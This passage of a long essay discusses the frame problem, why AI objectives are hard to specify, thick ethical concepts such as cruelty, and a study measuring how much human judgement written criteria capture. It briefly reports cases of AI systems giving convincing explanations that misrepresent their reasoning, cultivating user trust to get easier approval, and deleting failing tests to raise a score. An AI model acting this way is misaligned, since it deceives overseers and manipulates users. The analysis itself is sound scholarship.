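The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), introduced the broader problem with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 had that information but failed to work out that the bomb would come too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 is still deducing them when the bomb explodes, having just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but it sits outside the room listing the thousands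 it has decided to ignore until its bomb goes off too.

R1D1's conclusion about the walls is a correct frame axiom. Reiter's method would have produced it with less work, but the robot had no reason to consider the walls at all. The method makes it easy to state what follows from an action once somebody has listed the properties and causes. It doesn't help with making that list or deciding which conclusions are worth drawing, so solving the narrow problem left the broader one open.

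The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could limit in advance what might turn out to be relevant, and called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Relevance also depends on the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A programmer could write rules of relevance for each context, but to recognise which context it was in, the robot would need to know which features to look at. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, concluded that this approach leads to "a regress of contexts".

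Like Polanyi's regress of rules, this is a good reason to doubt that a list of rules could give a machine a sense of relevance. It leaves open whether a machine could acquire one another way, as people evidently do. Dennett thought the puzzle applied to people as well as to AI. Even making a midnight snack takes knowledge that nobody thinks to mention, such as the fact that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives.

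### Goals and their exceptions

Leaving something out of an objective is worse than leaving it out of a description. If a programmer doesn't specify how moving an object affects its colour, the program merely can't deduce the colour after a move. But a system gives no weight to an attribute that its overseer left out of the objective, so it may sacrifice that attribute, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender did with diversity.

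She could add prohibitions, but the list has no natural end. *Value is complex and fragile* gives the example of telling a mind without human common sense how to bake a cake, which would mean ruling out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. The prohibitions worth writing down also have exceptions. A firefighter should not break windows unless someone is trapped behind one. Even then, the firefighter should not break the window if the fresh air would feed the fire, unless the person will suffocate before anyone reaches her another way. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed something similar about facts. Their caller would fail if someone had torn the page out of the phone book or if the phone system was down, and they could always think of another exception.

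*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difficulty with a story. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome he specifies occurs. It does not take instructions in English, so he identifies his mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has a regret button and avoids futures in which he presses it, but a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for it.

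These deaths, like the story of King Midas, are weak evidence that some values cannot be stated, because the words "alive and unhurt" would have ruled out both the explosion and the fall.

The chance of an explosion also depends on how strongly his wish favours distance, because the pump only selects among things that might have happened anyway. Suppose that without the pump there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters bring his mother out alive, and a 1 in a million chance that an explosion throws her out. If he asks only for her to be outside, both outcomes satisfy the wish equally, and rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only if the wish favours the greater distance by a factor of more than 100,000. But asking only for her to be outside is also dangerous, since firefighters may be more likely to carry out her body than to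 reach her in time.

The rest of Yudkowsky's essay makes a stronger case. The man would also prefer that his mother not be badly burned, or terrified by the way she is rescued. He would accept the family dog's death but would prefer to avoid it. He would not trade another person's life for hers, but Yudkowsky asks whether he would trade a convicted murderer's, or every copy of a Bach fugue. The man can put each of these concerns into words once somebody raises it. But nobody could raise them all in advance, and his answer to one may depend on the others.

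Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", but he thinks a very long but finite description would cover every judgement a person would make. So even if he is right, the story shows that an adequate objective may have to be enormously long, not that it is impossible to state. That much detail is also needed only for something like the pump, which starts with no human values. The man could just shout "Get my mother out!" to a firefighter.

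### "Leave everything else as it is"

Reiter's method suggests that, instead of listing exceptions, the overseer could name what should change and tell the system to leave everything else as it is. That instruction would rule out blowing up the building, and it would also protect attributes that she cannot name. If builders have to leave a café's carpet in place, the café stays quiet, whether or not its regular customers know that quiet is what they like. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar formal result.

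"Everything else stays the same" works well as an assumption in logic because it is usually true, but as an instruction it is often impossible to follow or not what anyone wants. A rescuer has to force doors and soak carpets, so the instruction would forbid the rescue unless it allowed some changes.

To follow the more sensible-sounding instruction "change as little as possible", a system needs a way to count changes. Fodor illustrated the difficulty with the "fridgeon", his term for any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Nobody would count those changes, but only because people already know that fridgeons do not matter. A system that counted the wrong features might preserve the position of every chair and count the cat's death as a single change.

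"As it is" is also ambiguous when the world is already changing. If it means "as it is now", the system should put out the fire, but it should also stop children from growing. If it means "as it would have been without the system", the baseline is a world in which the mother died, so every phone call she makes after her rescue counts as a side effect. On that reading, the system should let the fire spread to the house next door, even if stopping it would be easy.

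The system can also avoid only the changes it foresees, so it again relies on Reiter's assumption that somebody has listed all the effects. If a cup has a spoon in it, a robot that takes the cup from a cupboard may believe it has moved only the cup.

The default therefore works best for small tasks in stable surroundings that people already like. It suits an instruction such as "Correct the spelling and change nothing else." Nobody could carry out "Reduce poverty and change nothing else", because reducing poverty would change many other things, some of them for the better.

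### When the system changes the world

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the situations that an AI system's own operation creates, because the system cannot anticipate what will be relevant in a world it has not yet brought about. He calls this the extended frame problem, and first published the argument in December 2025.

He gives two main examples. In one, developers train a system to value transparency, by which they mean giving clear explanations of its reasoning. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. In the other, an assistant must get users' explicit approval before any important action. It becomes part of their lives and wins their trust, because trusting users are easier to assist, and they begin to approve things they would otherwise have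 refused. Their approval is still consent in the sense the developers intended, but perhaps not in the sense that matters.

Spizzirri distinguishes this from distributional shift, in which a system meets a different mix of cases from those it was trained on. Developers can in principle correct distributional shift by retraining on new data. He argues that new data will not help in his examples, because the concepts themselves have split and people still express the data in the old ones.

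The examples do not support so strong a claim, because both distinctions are older than AI. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment gave clear explanations that left out what had influenced them. Courts have long set aside gifts to a trusted adviser who took advantage of the giver. In each case, only a narrow criterion, such as "the user said yes", went out of date, and a reader with the ordinary concept of consent could see what was wrong. Spizzirri himself explains the new problem in a few sentences of plain English, which an overseer could add to a written objective.

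New technology sometimes calls for a new decision. An old legal maxim gave landowners the air above their land up to the heavens, and even someone with a perfect understanding of the concept of property could not have deduced from that concept whether aeroplanes should be allowed to fly over. But lawmakers regularly deal with such cases, and two examples are not enough to show that every fixed encoding will fail.

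Spizzirri's consent example does involve more than an ordinary change of circumstances, because the assistant itself causes the change. A new fashion or law has no particular tendency to expose the weak points of an objective, whereas the assistant changes its users in the direction that makes their approval easier to get. The obvious check, asking the users, no longer works because the assistant has changed their judgement. Part of this is the familiar problem with proxies. Spizzirri himself describes reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score well without being good, as the extended frame problem in action.

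Spizzirri also limits his claim to closed specifications, his term for those that people no longer revise in response to what happens. He accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and that frequent revision can keep the misfit tolerable. His argument is therefore against trying to specify enough once and for all, and it leaves room for an objective that an overseer keeps correcting.

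He replies that retraining today only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", and that autonomous systems need values that form and change through continuing interaction with people. This proposal is hard to judge because he leaves the design of such a system to later papers. He concedes the force of the objection that his "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution. Meanwhile, a series of snapshots may be good enough if each new one arrives before the old one has done much harm. Whether it arrives in time depends on how fast the system changes things and on whether anyone notices.

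### What language models have changed

Fodor and Dreyfus aimed their arguments at programs that store facts as sentences and consult them by rule. Language models instead learn from huge amounts of text what people usually treat as relevant. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 12 of them, one in two versions, on a task about relevance. Each model had to guide a visitor to a library and decide which of ten facts about the city mattered, among them an apartment building that might collapse, delayed trains and mimosas in bloom. It then had to revise the route when a path closed and the visitor asked to go on to a museum by train. Several commercial models scored consistently well, while the smaller open models varied. The test was fairly easy, because it used a single scenario that Oka had already reduced to ten facts, and Dennett's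 robots had no such shortlist. Even so, a program that relied on rules of relevance would have needed a rule to deal with facts like the mimosas being in bloom.

Oddly, models had more trouble with the narrow problem. *ProRAC* (2025) tested them on formal puzzles about actions and found errors that it links to the frame problem. In one puzzle about stacked blocks, a model correctly inferred that the block it had put on the table was clear (had nothing on top of it), but missed that another block was now clear too. Models also invented preconditions and so judged possible actions to be impossible. Classical programs, by contrast, could track the blocks perfectly but had no way to select which facts about a room were worth considering. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the errors are better evidence of where the difficulty lay than of what the best models get wrong now.

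This reduces what an overseer has to spell out. Someone who asks a capable model to plan her mother's journey home does not need to rule out explosions, just as the buyer in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example does not need to tell a grocer that the peas must not be rotten. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude also relies on its reader to understand what is left unstated.

But a model's grasp of relevance helps only where the model interprets the objective. Developers also train models on scores calculated by a program, such as the share of software tests that pass, and the program counts only what its programmers specified. A model may understand that nobody wants it to delete the failing tests and still get a higher score for deleting them. The frame problem is as serious for that part of the objective as it was for the Outcome Pump.

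An AI could also understand what people want left alone without wanting to leave it alone. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that the essay is about how much a superintelligence would have to value, not what it could understand or predict. Whether today's models share human values is a separate question.

General knowledge covers only what people generally want. From it, a model can infer that a woman would like to escape a burning house unhurt, and probably that she would like her cat to escape too. It cannot infer that she would give up everything else she owns for a box of letters under the bed. She could mention the letters if asked what she would most hate to lose. Asking would not help with something she would miss but could not name.

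## Can words such as cruel and kind be defined without evaluating?

Kindness, by contrast, is easy to name. An overseer can ask a system to be kind when it answers letters from bereaved customers. But to explain kindness to a reader without that concept, she would have to describe what happens, such as who said what and who got hurt. Many philosophers think this is impossible because of the sort of concept kindness is.

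Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include treachery, brutality and courage. He describes them as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding" (quoted in Davis 2022, *Thick concepts and reasons for action*). Whether an act was treacherous depends on what happened, and people who have the concept can agree about a new case. But calling an act treacherous usually also gives someone a reason not to do it. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, express an evaluation but convey very little else. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, compares hearing that Maddy is bad with hearing that she is wicked. Both remarks express disapproval, but the second gives a better idea of how she behaves.

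### Rude and lewd

In 1958 Philippa Foot proposed a description that would guarantee that a thick term applies. She argued that nobody can consistently accept that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect while denying that it is rude. Calling an act rude condemns it, so a plain description would then entail a condemnation through the meanings of words alone. Foot was attacking the principle, usually credited to David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". If her argument succeeded, an overseer could state the description and leave out the evaluation.

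The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out a common reply, which applies the same reasoning to "lewd": an act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a certain way. Plenty of people would agree that the act is an overt sexual display but deny that it is bad. They would not be contradicting themselves, because they reject the sexual morality that "lewd" normally conveys. Foot could answer that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. Perhaps the display is lewd, and the objector just dislikes saying so. But if the objector can admit that it is lewd and still see nothing bad in it, the description does not imply that the display is bad.

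Foot's description has two further weaknesses as part of an objective. Asking whether arriving ten minutes late indicates a lack of respect is much like asking whether it is rude, so a reader who can't answer one question probably can't answer the other. The description also misses some rude acts, such as a sneer that offends nobody because its target doesn't notice it. Foot needed only a sufficient condition for rudeness, but an overseer who wants to rule out rudeness needs a description that covers every rude act and nothing else.

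### The outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that an evaluative word need not pick out any feature that can be described in neutral terms. He was replying to R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who thought that a value judgement combines sensitivity to some neutral feature of the world with an attitude towards it. If they were right, we should be able to separate the two and say which neutral feature each evaluative word picks out.

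McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to learn its word for it. She doesn't have to share the community's admiration for the virtue, since many people use a word correctly without sharing the attitude behind it. But she sets out to learn the word without even trying to make sense of that admiration, which is odder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out the argument using the word "chaste".

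1. If a non-evaluative description settled which acts are chaste, and the word merely added approval, then an outsider could learn to apply "chaste" to new cases without any grasp of why the community values chastity.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. So no non-evaluative description settles which acts are chaste.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument depends mostly on the second premise. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) supports that premise with an example of filial piety, the Chinese virtue of honouring one's parents. A man who is no longer young puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common, yet have no idea why they count as filial piety. She could probably recognise another dance, but she would not know whether cooking the parents' favourite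 meal also counts, or whether the man could hire a dancer instead.

Williams accepted the argument and held that even an anthropologist has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of such a word before she can predict how people will use it. The premise seems right about human visitors, and even some opponents of McDowell's conclusion grant it. But it is a prediction that a certain sort of learner would fail, and philosophers have supported it with examples like these rather than by testing anyone.

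### More than a missing definition

If McDowell's conclusion were only about what words mean, cruelty might still have a non-evaluative formula that nobody has in mind when using the word and that some future researcher will discover. Water has a formula of this kind. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing about hydrogen, so H₂O was no part of what they meant by it. Yet the formula picks out the same stuff, and a chemist can use it to test a sample.

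An outsider who found that formula could apply "cruel" correctly without understanding what is bad about cruelty. The second premise therefore has to rule out hidden formulas as well as definitions. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the argument's real conclusion to be shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative term covers share no unifying similarity that can be described in non-evaluative terms. The thesis rules out such a similarity whether it is part of the word's meaning or something science might discover.

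That is a very strong thesis. Väyrynen explains in *Shapelessness in Context* that it concerns every actual and possible case, and that even a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words would refute it. So philosophers' failure to define cruelty is only weak evidence for the thesis.

People who think such words can't be defined without evaluating usually point to the variety of cases they cover. Margaret Little notes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. In another example, quoted by Väyrynen, it might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who desperately wants it, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. It might be kinder still to share the chocolate if somebody has just hurt her feelings. The complications seem endless, but a short rule can cover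 endlessly many cases. The digits of pi never end or settle into a repeating cycle, yet a short program can generate as many of them as anyone likes.

McDowell claimed less than some of his followers. His opponents argued that cruel acts must share a non-evaluative pattern because of supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. McDowell replied that supervenience only requires exactly similar acts to receive the same verdict, and a list of acts with no pattern could meet that requirement. His reply removes one reason for rejecting shapelessness but does not give a reason to believe it. Kirchin, who thinks that nobody can split thick concepts into description and evaluation, concedes that the argument from shapelessness "does not quite work" and defends his view in another way.

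If shapelessness is true, it affects thin concepts as well. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that McDowell never distinguishes thick concepts from thin ones in his paper and that his argument concerns evaluation in general. An overseer who replaced "cruel" with "wrong" would have the same difficulty with a reader who had no evaluative concepts.

### Analyses that leave some evaluation in

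Some philosophers accept that the outsider would fail but still think thick concepts have separate descriptive and evaluative parts. On their view, the description narrows down the candidates, and an evaluation picks out the right ones.

In 1992 Stephan Burton suggested that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Someone who takes a benefit for herself when she could have given the same benefit to each of two other people may not be selfish, but she may be if she could have given it to each of seven. The meaning of the word doesn't specify which instances count as selfish, which explains why an outsider who knew only that selfish people put themselves first would make mistakes. One question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, is whether anyone could tell which details matter without already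 understanding "selfish".

In *From Thick to Thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) offer two patterns of analysis, the first of which leaves the description incomplete. They suggest that to call a distribution just is roughly to judge it good because of some property it has as a distribution, without specifying which property. Two people can share this concept even if one thinks just distributions are equal and the other thinks they are proportional to merit. An outsider who knew only the descriptive part could work out that helping a stranger is not an example of distributive justice, but she could not tell which distributions are just.

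In their second pattern, the description itself contains a further evaluation. Courage, for example, involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, whereas someone who resists a robber demanding "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Nobody can tell these cases apart without judging that Greek civilisation was worth dying for and that a nickel is not.

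Elstein and Hurka use the same idea to answer Hilary Putnam's objection about cruelty. Putnam pointed out that surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, though they were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. So cruelty can't just mean causing deep suffering. Elstein and Hurka suggest that it involves causing some evil, out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. This excludes the surgeons, who neither wanted their patients to suffer nor were indifferent to their pain. It can include the debaucher, because a wasted talent is an evil or at least the loss of a great good.

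These analyses could help someone write an objective. A reader told only to avoid cruelty might look for pain, but with the analysis she would know to consider motives and other kinds of harm. She would also need fewer separate evaluations, because a view about what is good and bad for people would help her apply "courageous" and "benevolent" as well as "cruel".

Sometimes the missing evaluation is a number. Suppose a woman gives her own child's happiness 20 times as much weight as a stranger's. She is nepotistic if the right ratio is 10 to 1, but not if it is 30 to 1. A program could apply either standard, but somebody would first have to choose the ratio, because it is not part of the meaning of "nepotism".

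So the analyses reduce thick concepts to thin ones without removing evaluation. Elstein and Hurka themselves point out that if no set of general principles captures what is good, none will capture courage either. This does not trouble them, because they set out only to show that thick concepts have separable parts.

The analyses also leave open whether shapelessness is true. Roberts distinguishes two ways for them to avoid the outsider argument. The first allows that some finite set of non-evaluative properties always makes an act, for example, tactful, but leaves the full set out of the word's meaning. The term would then have a shape, even if outsiders found it very hard to detect. The second holds that whether a property counts depends on context in ways that no manageable set of principles could capture. Simon Blackburn imagines people who use "fat" with a sneer but exempt the tenor Luciano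 Pavarotti because his other qualities are too impressive for contempt. If no list could capture their reasons for making exceptions, the word plus a sneer will have no non-evaluative equivalent, even though anyone can distinguish the description from the sneer.

### Red, horse and painful

A definition may also be missing because a word's meaning depends on context. Väyrynen suggests that this is true of many thick terms, so there may be no single description that fits all their uses. How offensive a remark has to be to count as rude may vary with the setting, and a person can be generous with money, time or sympathy. "Tall" also depends on context, since a man of 1.8 metres is tall for a jockey but not for a professional basketball player, but this doesn't make height mysterious. An overseer can often supply the context, for example by asking for a letter that is not rude by the standards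 of a bank writing to its customers.

Väyrynen also points out that words such as "red", "horse" and "painful" have proved very hard to define in independent terms, although none of them is evaluative. Biologists have similar trouble describing bodily structures in terms of genes and cells. Knocking out a gene can leave an organism's development unchanged because another gene does the same job, while removing a few cells can badly disrupt it. So even if cruelty can't be defined without relying on the concept of cruelty, the reason may have nothing to do with values, since the same may be true of pain.

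This doesn't refute shapelessness, since evaluative terms could be shapeless along with many others, but it makes the thesis less worrying for AI. Nobody has written a definition of a horse that a program could apply directly to the pixels of a photograph, yet programs can recognise horses in photographs because developers trained them on examples. If "cruel" is hard to define only in the way that "horse" is, developers can try training programs on examples of cruelty too.

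### Must there be a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how our moral verdicts change as we learn more facts. We learn that someone has broken a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we hear that breaking the promise saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

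Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, as Tsu reports it, starts from how people learn moral words. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples and then apply it to cases they have never met, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The best explanation, they argue, is that the cases have something in common and that learners pick it up. If the cases were only "a mess" at the non-evaluative level, it would be incredible that people apply the same word to them so consistently.

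The cases may share something very complicated, and it may take an either-or form. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have nothing in common beyond being games, only overlapping similarities. Suppose that the first and second of four games share feature A, the second and third share B, and the third and fourth share C. No single feature belongs to all four, but each game has A or B or C.

Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies. One, which he takes from Jay Garfield, is that limited learners could pick up a pattern only if it were short and clear, and somebody should have stated such a pattern by now. This was a reasonable challenge in 2012 but is less persuasive today, because programs have learned to recognise horses from a finite number of pictures, and what they learned is neither short nor clear to anyone who inspects it.

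Another reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people are quicker to identify a robin as a bird than to identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. The finding is a good objection to the idea of a shared feature. But a finite learner can also pick up and use resemblance to typical examples, so a term that people apply this way could still be learnable from non-evaluative similarities.

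Tsu also gives the example of jade, a word people consistently use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. He argues that being "either jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as a real similarity, just as "either stealing or killing" would not give anyone a moral principle. This seems a fair point about whether the things called jade belong together, but a machine sorting jade from other stones would need only the either-or description. So a term could lack the unity that philosophers are arguing about and still be easy for a machine to apply.

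The most serious reply accepts that there must be a pattern but questions whether it is non-evaluative. A child who sees what is wrong with both kicking the dog and teasing a sensitive classmate may go on to recognise that leaving someone out of a party can be cruel. She may have learned just that these acts are cruel. In Tsu's version, drawn from McDowell, people group the acts together because the people share certain responses, such as a sense of what is outrageous or what counts as a rebuke. Someone from another society might need to acquire those responses, or at least understand them, before the grouping made sense. That people learn moral words therefore shows that there is something to learn, but not that an outsider could learn it.

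Jackson, Pettit and Smith could insist that people's responses must depend on how things are. A person who judges an act cruel has seen or heard something, and a finite brain has processed it. In principle, then, a complete non-evaluative account of the act and the people judging it would predict their verdict. But this would be a pattern in what people call cruel, while defenders of shapelessness are making a claim about what is cruel, which people can get wrong. They can also deny that a description of everyone's brain reveals any similarity among the acts. An AI's overseer has less reason to care about that second objection, because a system that predicted her considered verdicts would be useful to her whether or not the acts had anything else in common.

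### From undefinable to unlearnable

An overseer who reads that cruelty has no definition, and concludes that no machine could ever learn what it is, is treating three different claims as one.

- **No definition in non-evaluative terms.** Nobody can state what makes an act cruel without using some evaluative word.
- **No finite list of rules.** Nobody can write a set of rules that a reader could apply to settle every case, even if the rules may include words such as "good" and "evil".
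- **Not learnable from examples.** No learner could come to judge new cases well by studying old ones.

A concept without a non-evaluative definition may still be learnable from examples. Almost everyone who knows what "cruel" means learned it in childhood from examples, stories and corrections, without hearing a non-evaluative definition. McDowell himself assumes in his argument that members of the community have learned their word and can apply it to new cases.

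The lack of a non-evaluative definition also does not rule out a finite list of rules, because the rules could contain evaluative words, as Elstein and Hurka's one-sentence account of courage does. Even if no list of rules were adequate, people might still learn the concept by living among those who use it, as they learn what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) starts from real difficulties in defining harm, such as whether it includes amputating a limb to save a life. Young concludes that no method could specify harm completely, whether it used explicit rules, learned preferences or more data.

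The proof uses information theory. Let O be the correct verdict, harmful or not harmful, on a case chosen at random, and let S be the system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the verdict is before anyone consults S. The mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty S removes:

I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S)

Here H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting S. Young's theorem is that I(O;S) is always less than H(O), so some uncertainty must remain. Young's reason is that the true standard of harm lies outside the system and so contains information the system lacks.

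A record can be complete even though it is separate from what it records. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result in a notebook. The uncertainty about the toss, H(O), is one bit. A correct entry removes all of it, so H(O|S) is zero and I(O;S) equals H(O), even though the coin is outside the notebook. Young's proof therefore assumes what it needs to show, that nobody could ever put all the relevant information into the specification. Young also proposes testing whether I(O;S) is no greater than H(O), but this is true of any two such variables, so no experiment could refute it.

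The paper's example of medical triage raises a different problem. A system told to minimise harm may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury. People disagree about which choice does less harm, and if there is no settled answer, more data will not provide one. That would be a gap in the standard itself, and human doctors would face it too. Young recommends that AI systems recognise their uncertainty and act cautiously where it is high. The advice is sensible even though the proof fails, because a learner can be good at applying a concept and still get some cases wrong.

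### A language model is not the outsider

Shapelessness could still make learning harder for some machines. If developers gave a program only bare descriptions of thousands of acts, each marked "cruel" or "not cruel", many patterns would fit the examples. A child who knows what it is like to be hurt would ignore most of those patterns, but the program might associate cruelty with raised voices. It would be in much the same position as McDowell's outsider.

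Language models learn from far more than labelled acts. Their training text includes novels, apologies, advice columns and arguments about whether a joke was cruel or merely blunt. In these texts, people explain why they object to something, and others tell them they are overreacting. McDowell's outsider does not try to understand the concerns behind a word, whereas a model learns from insiders discussing those concerns at length. A model is more like Williams's anthropologist would be if she had read nearly everything the community had written.

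McDowell's second premise is about whether a learner can apply the word to new cases. If a model can do that, an overseer can use the word in instructions to it, even if the model only predicts what people with the concept would say and does not grasp the point of the word. The outsider argument gives no reason to expect a model with this training to fail, but whether it will succeed is a question for experiments. Companies that use thick words in written constitutions for their models are relying on the models to apply those words correctly to new cases.

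Knowing how to use a word also doesn't settle whether to promote or condemn what it describes. The same training text teaches a model to use "chaste" and "blasphemous", and an overseer may want it to understand both words without promoting chastity or condemning blasphemy. Even a quality she usually values can be bad in some cases. Frugality is usually a virtue, but Blackburn gives the example of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality, for whom it is a fault. Davis notes that extravagance with money may be a worry, while a Christmas pantomime would be worse without extravagant costumes. Whoever follows an instruction to be frugal therefore has to be able to tell when frugality is out of place.

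### How to test for shapelessness

Researchers could test this directly by putting people in the position of the outsider McDowell imagined. They could give two groups the same labelled examples of an unfamiliar community's moral term, described without evaluative language. One group would also read why the term matters to the community. Both groups would then judge new cases that did not closely resemble the examples. If McDowell is right, the group given only examples should keep making mistakes even after seeing a great many examples.

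People would make poor outsiders, though, because they can hardly help guessing at the point. Anyone who sees a man dancing for his parents will wonder whether he is trying to please them. Researchers have more control over what a machine learns, so they could train one model on text without evaluative language, show it the labelled examples, and compare it with a second model that had also learned from the community's ordinary talk. The test would also need a non-evaluative control word, such as "painful". If the first model had just as much trouble with that word, its failure with "cruel" would support Väyrynen's view that the difficulty is not special to values.

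If the first model did well, that would count against McDowell's second premise, at least for that word. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have needed more examples, or the pattern might exist but be too complex for it to find. Removing evaluative language from the training text would also be difficult and controversial. Kirchin thinks many words are neither clearly evaluative nor clearly non-evaluative, and suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" may be evaluative. Removing too little would leave clues to the community's point of view, and removing too much might leave the model unable to interpret the cases.

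An overseer who wants a kind system has no reason to handicap it in this way. If the first model failed and the second succeeded, she would have good evidence that a learner needs the community's ordinary talk. She could then include that talk in the training data.

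## How much judgement is left over when every criterion people can name has been added?

Even a reader who understands words such as "cruel" and "tactful" needs to know which qualities the overseer cares about and how much each one counts. The overseer could write a very long list of them. If the list predicted her judgements as well as any other method could, it would leave little unstated. If adding criteria stopped improving the predictions while another method still predicted her judgements better, the difference would give some idea of how much the list left out.

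Spangher and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026, using 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are decisions people had already made outside the study, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke. Each of the 42 tasks is to predict one kind of decision from the text. The main figures use only the 28 tasks with complete results.

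### Programs, criteria and examples

Each task has up to three predictors. The first uses only programs, which might count paragraphs or check whether a software change breaks any tests. The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, these include "no stumbles read aloud" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning". The third, the full model, learns from the texts and how people judged them, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has named. The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts people's judgements than the second predictor does.

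They score each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve). Pick at random one text that people preferred and one that they did not. The AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks the preferred text higher. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1, so only the part above 0.5 counts as successful prediction. The articulated share is the part of the full model's success that the criteria can match:

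articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

This share means little unless the list of criteria is close to the best possible. To find criteria, the researchers showed a language model some texts and how people had judged them, asked it what might explain the differences in judgement, and then showed it the cases its criteria got wrong. They also used 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

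They estimated what the search had missed by adapting capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not caught. If most of the animals in the latest catch had not been caught before, many more are probably still out there. Suppose a search has raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria in its last round were new. If searches tend to find the most useful criteria first, the missing ones should add no more than G × μ / (1 − μ) to the AUC.

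A different problem with the full model is that it can learn cues unrelated to quality. On a mathematics question site, the answer posted earlier beats the later one in 67% of comparisons, and an answer that opens by adding to previous ones shows that it came late. Spangher and colleagues therefore tested for spurious cues. One test scrambles the words of each text. A criterion meant to measure suspense should fail on scrambled stories, and if it still works, it must be responding to something like length or vocabulary. To check the whole set of tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The tests caught both criteria that relied on the mark, including one disguised as "typographic closure after the punchline".

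### Votes for stories

Their most detailed case comes from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The second predictor has an AUC of 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. Capture-recapture also suggests that the missing criteria would add little. The search had raised the AUC by 0.015, and 37% of the criteria in its last round were new, so the missing ones should add at most 0.015 × 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.009. The full model reaches 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the criteria therefore account for 0.165 of the full model's 0.292, an articulated share of about 57%.

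Both numbers in that fraction are open to challenge. Spangher and colleagues also ran three criteria-finding methods published by other researchers. When they added the resulting criteria to their own list, its AUC rose to 0.703, well above the supposed limit. Capture-recapture can only estimate what the same search would find if it continued, and a different search may find other criteria. The estimate was not very reliable even for a single search. When they cut searches short and compared the estimate with what later rounds found, it held in 18 of 30 cases, although their main text reports 30 of 30.

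They also identified 70 spurious cues in the story data, such as short, choppy paragraphs. Subtracting the contribution of these cues lowers the full model's AUC to 0.737. The articulated share therefore depends on which list and which version of the full model one uses.

| Criteria | Share of the original full model (0.792) | Share of the corrected full model (0.737) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own list (0.665) | 57% | 70% |
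| With other methods' criteria added (0.703) | 70% | 86% |

The correction probably goes too far, because it also removes real quality that accompanies a cue, as when a better story is also longer. It doesn't remove any benefit the criteria get from the same cues. So with the longer list, the share is probably between 70% and 86%.

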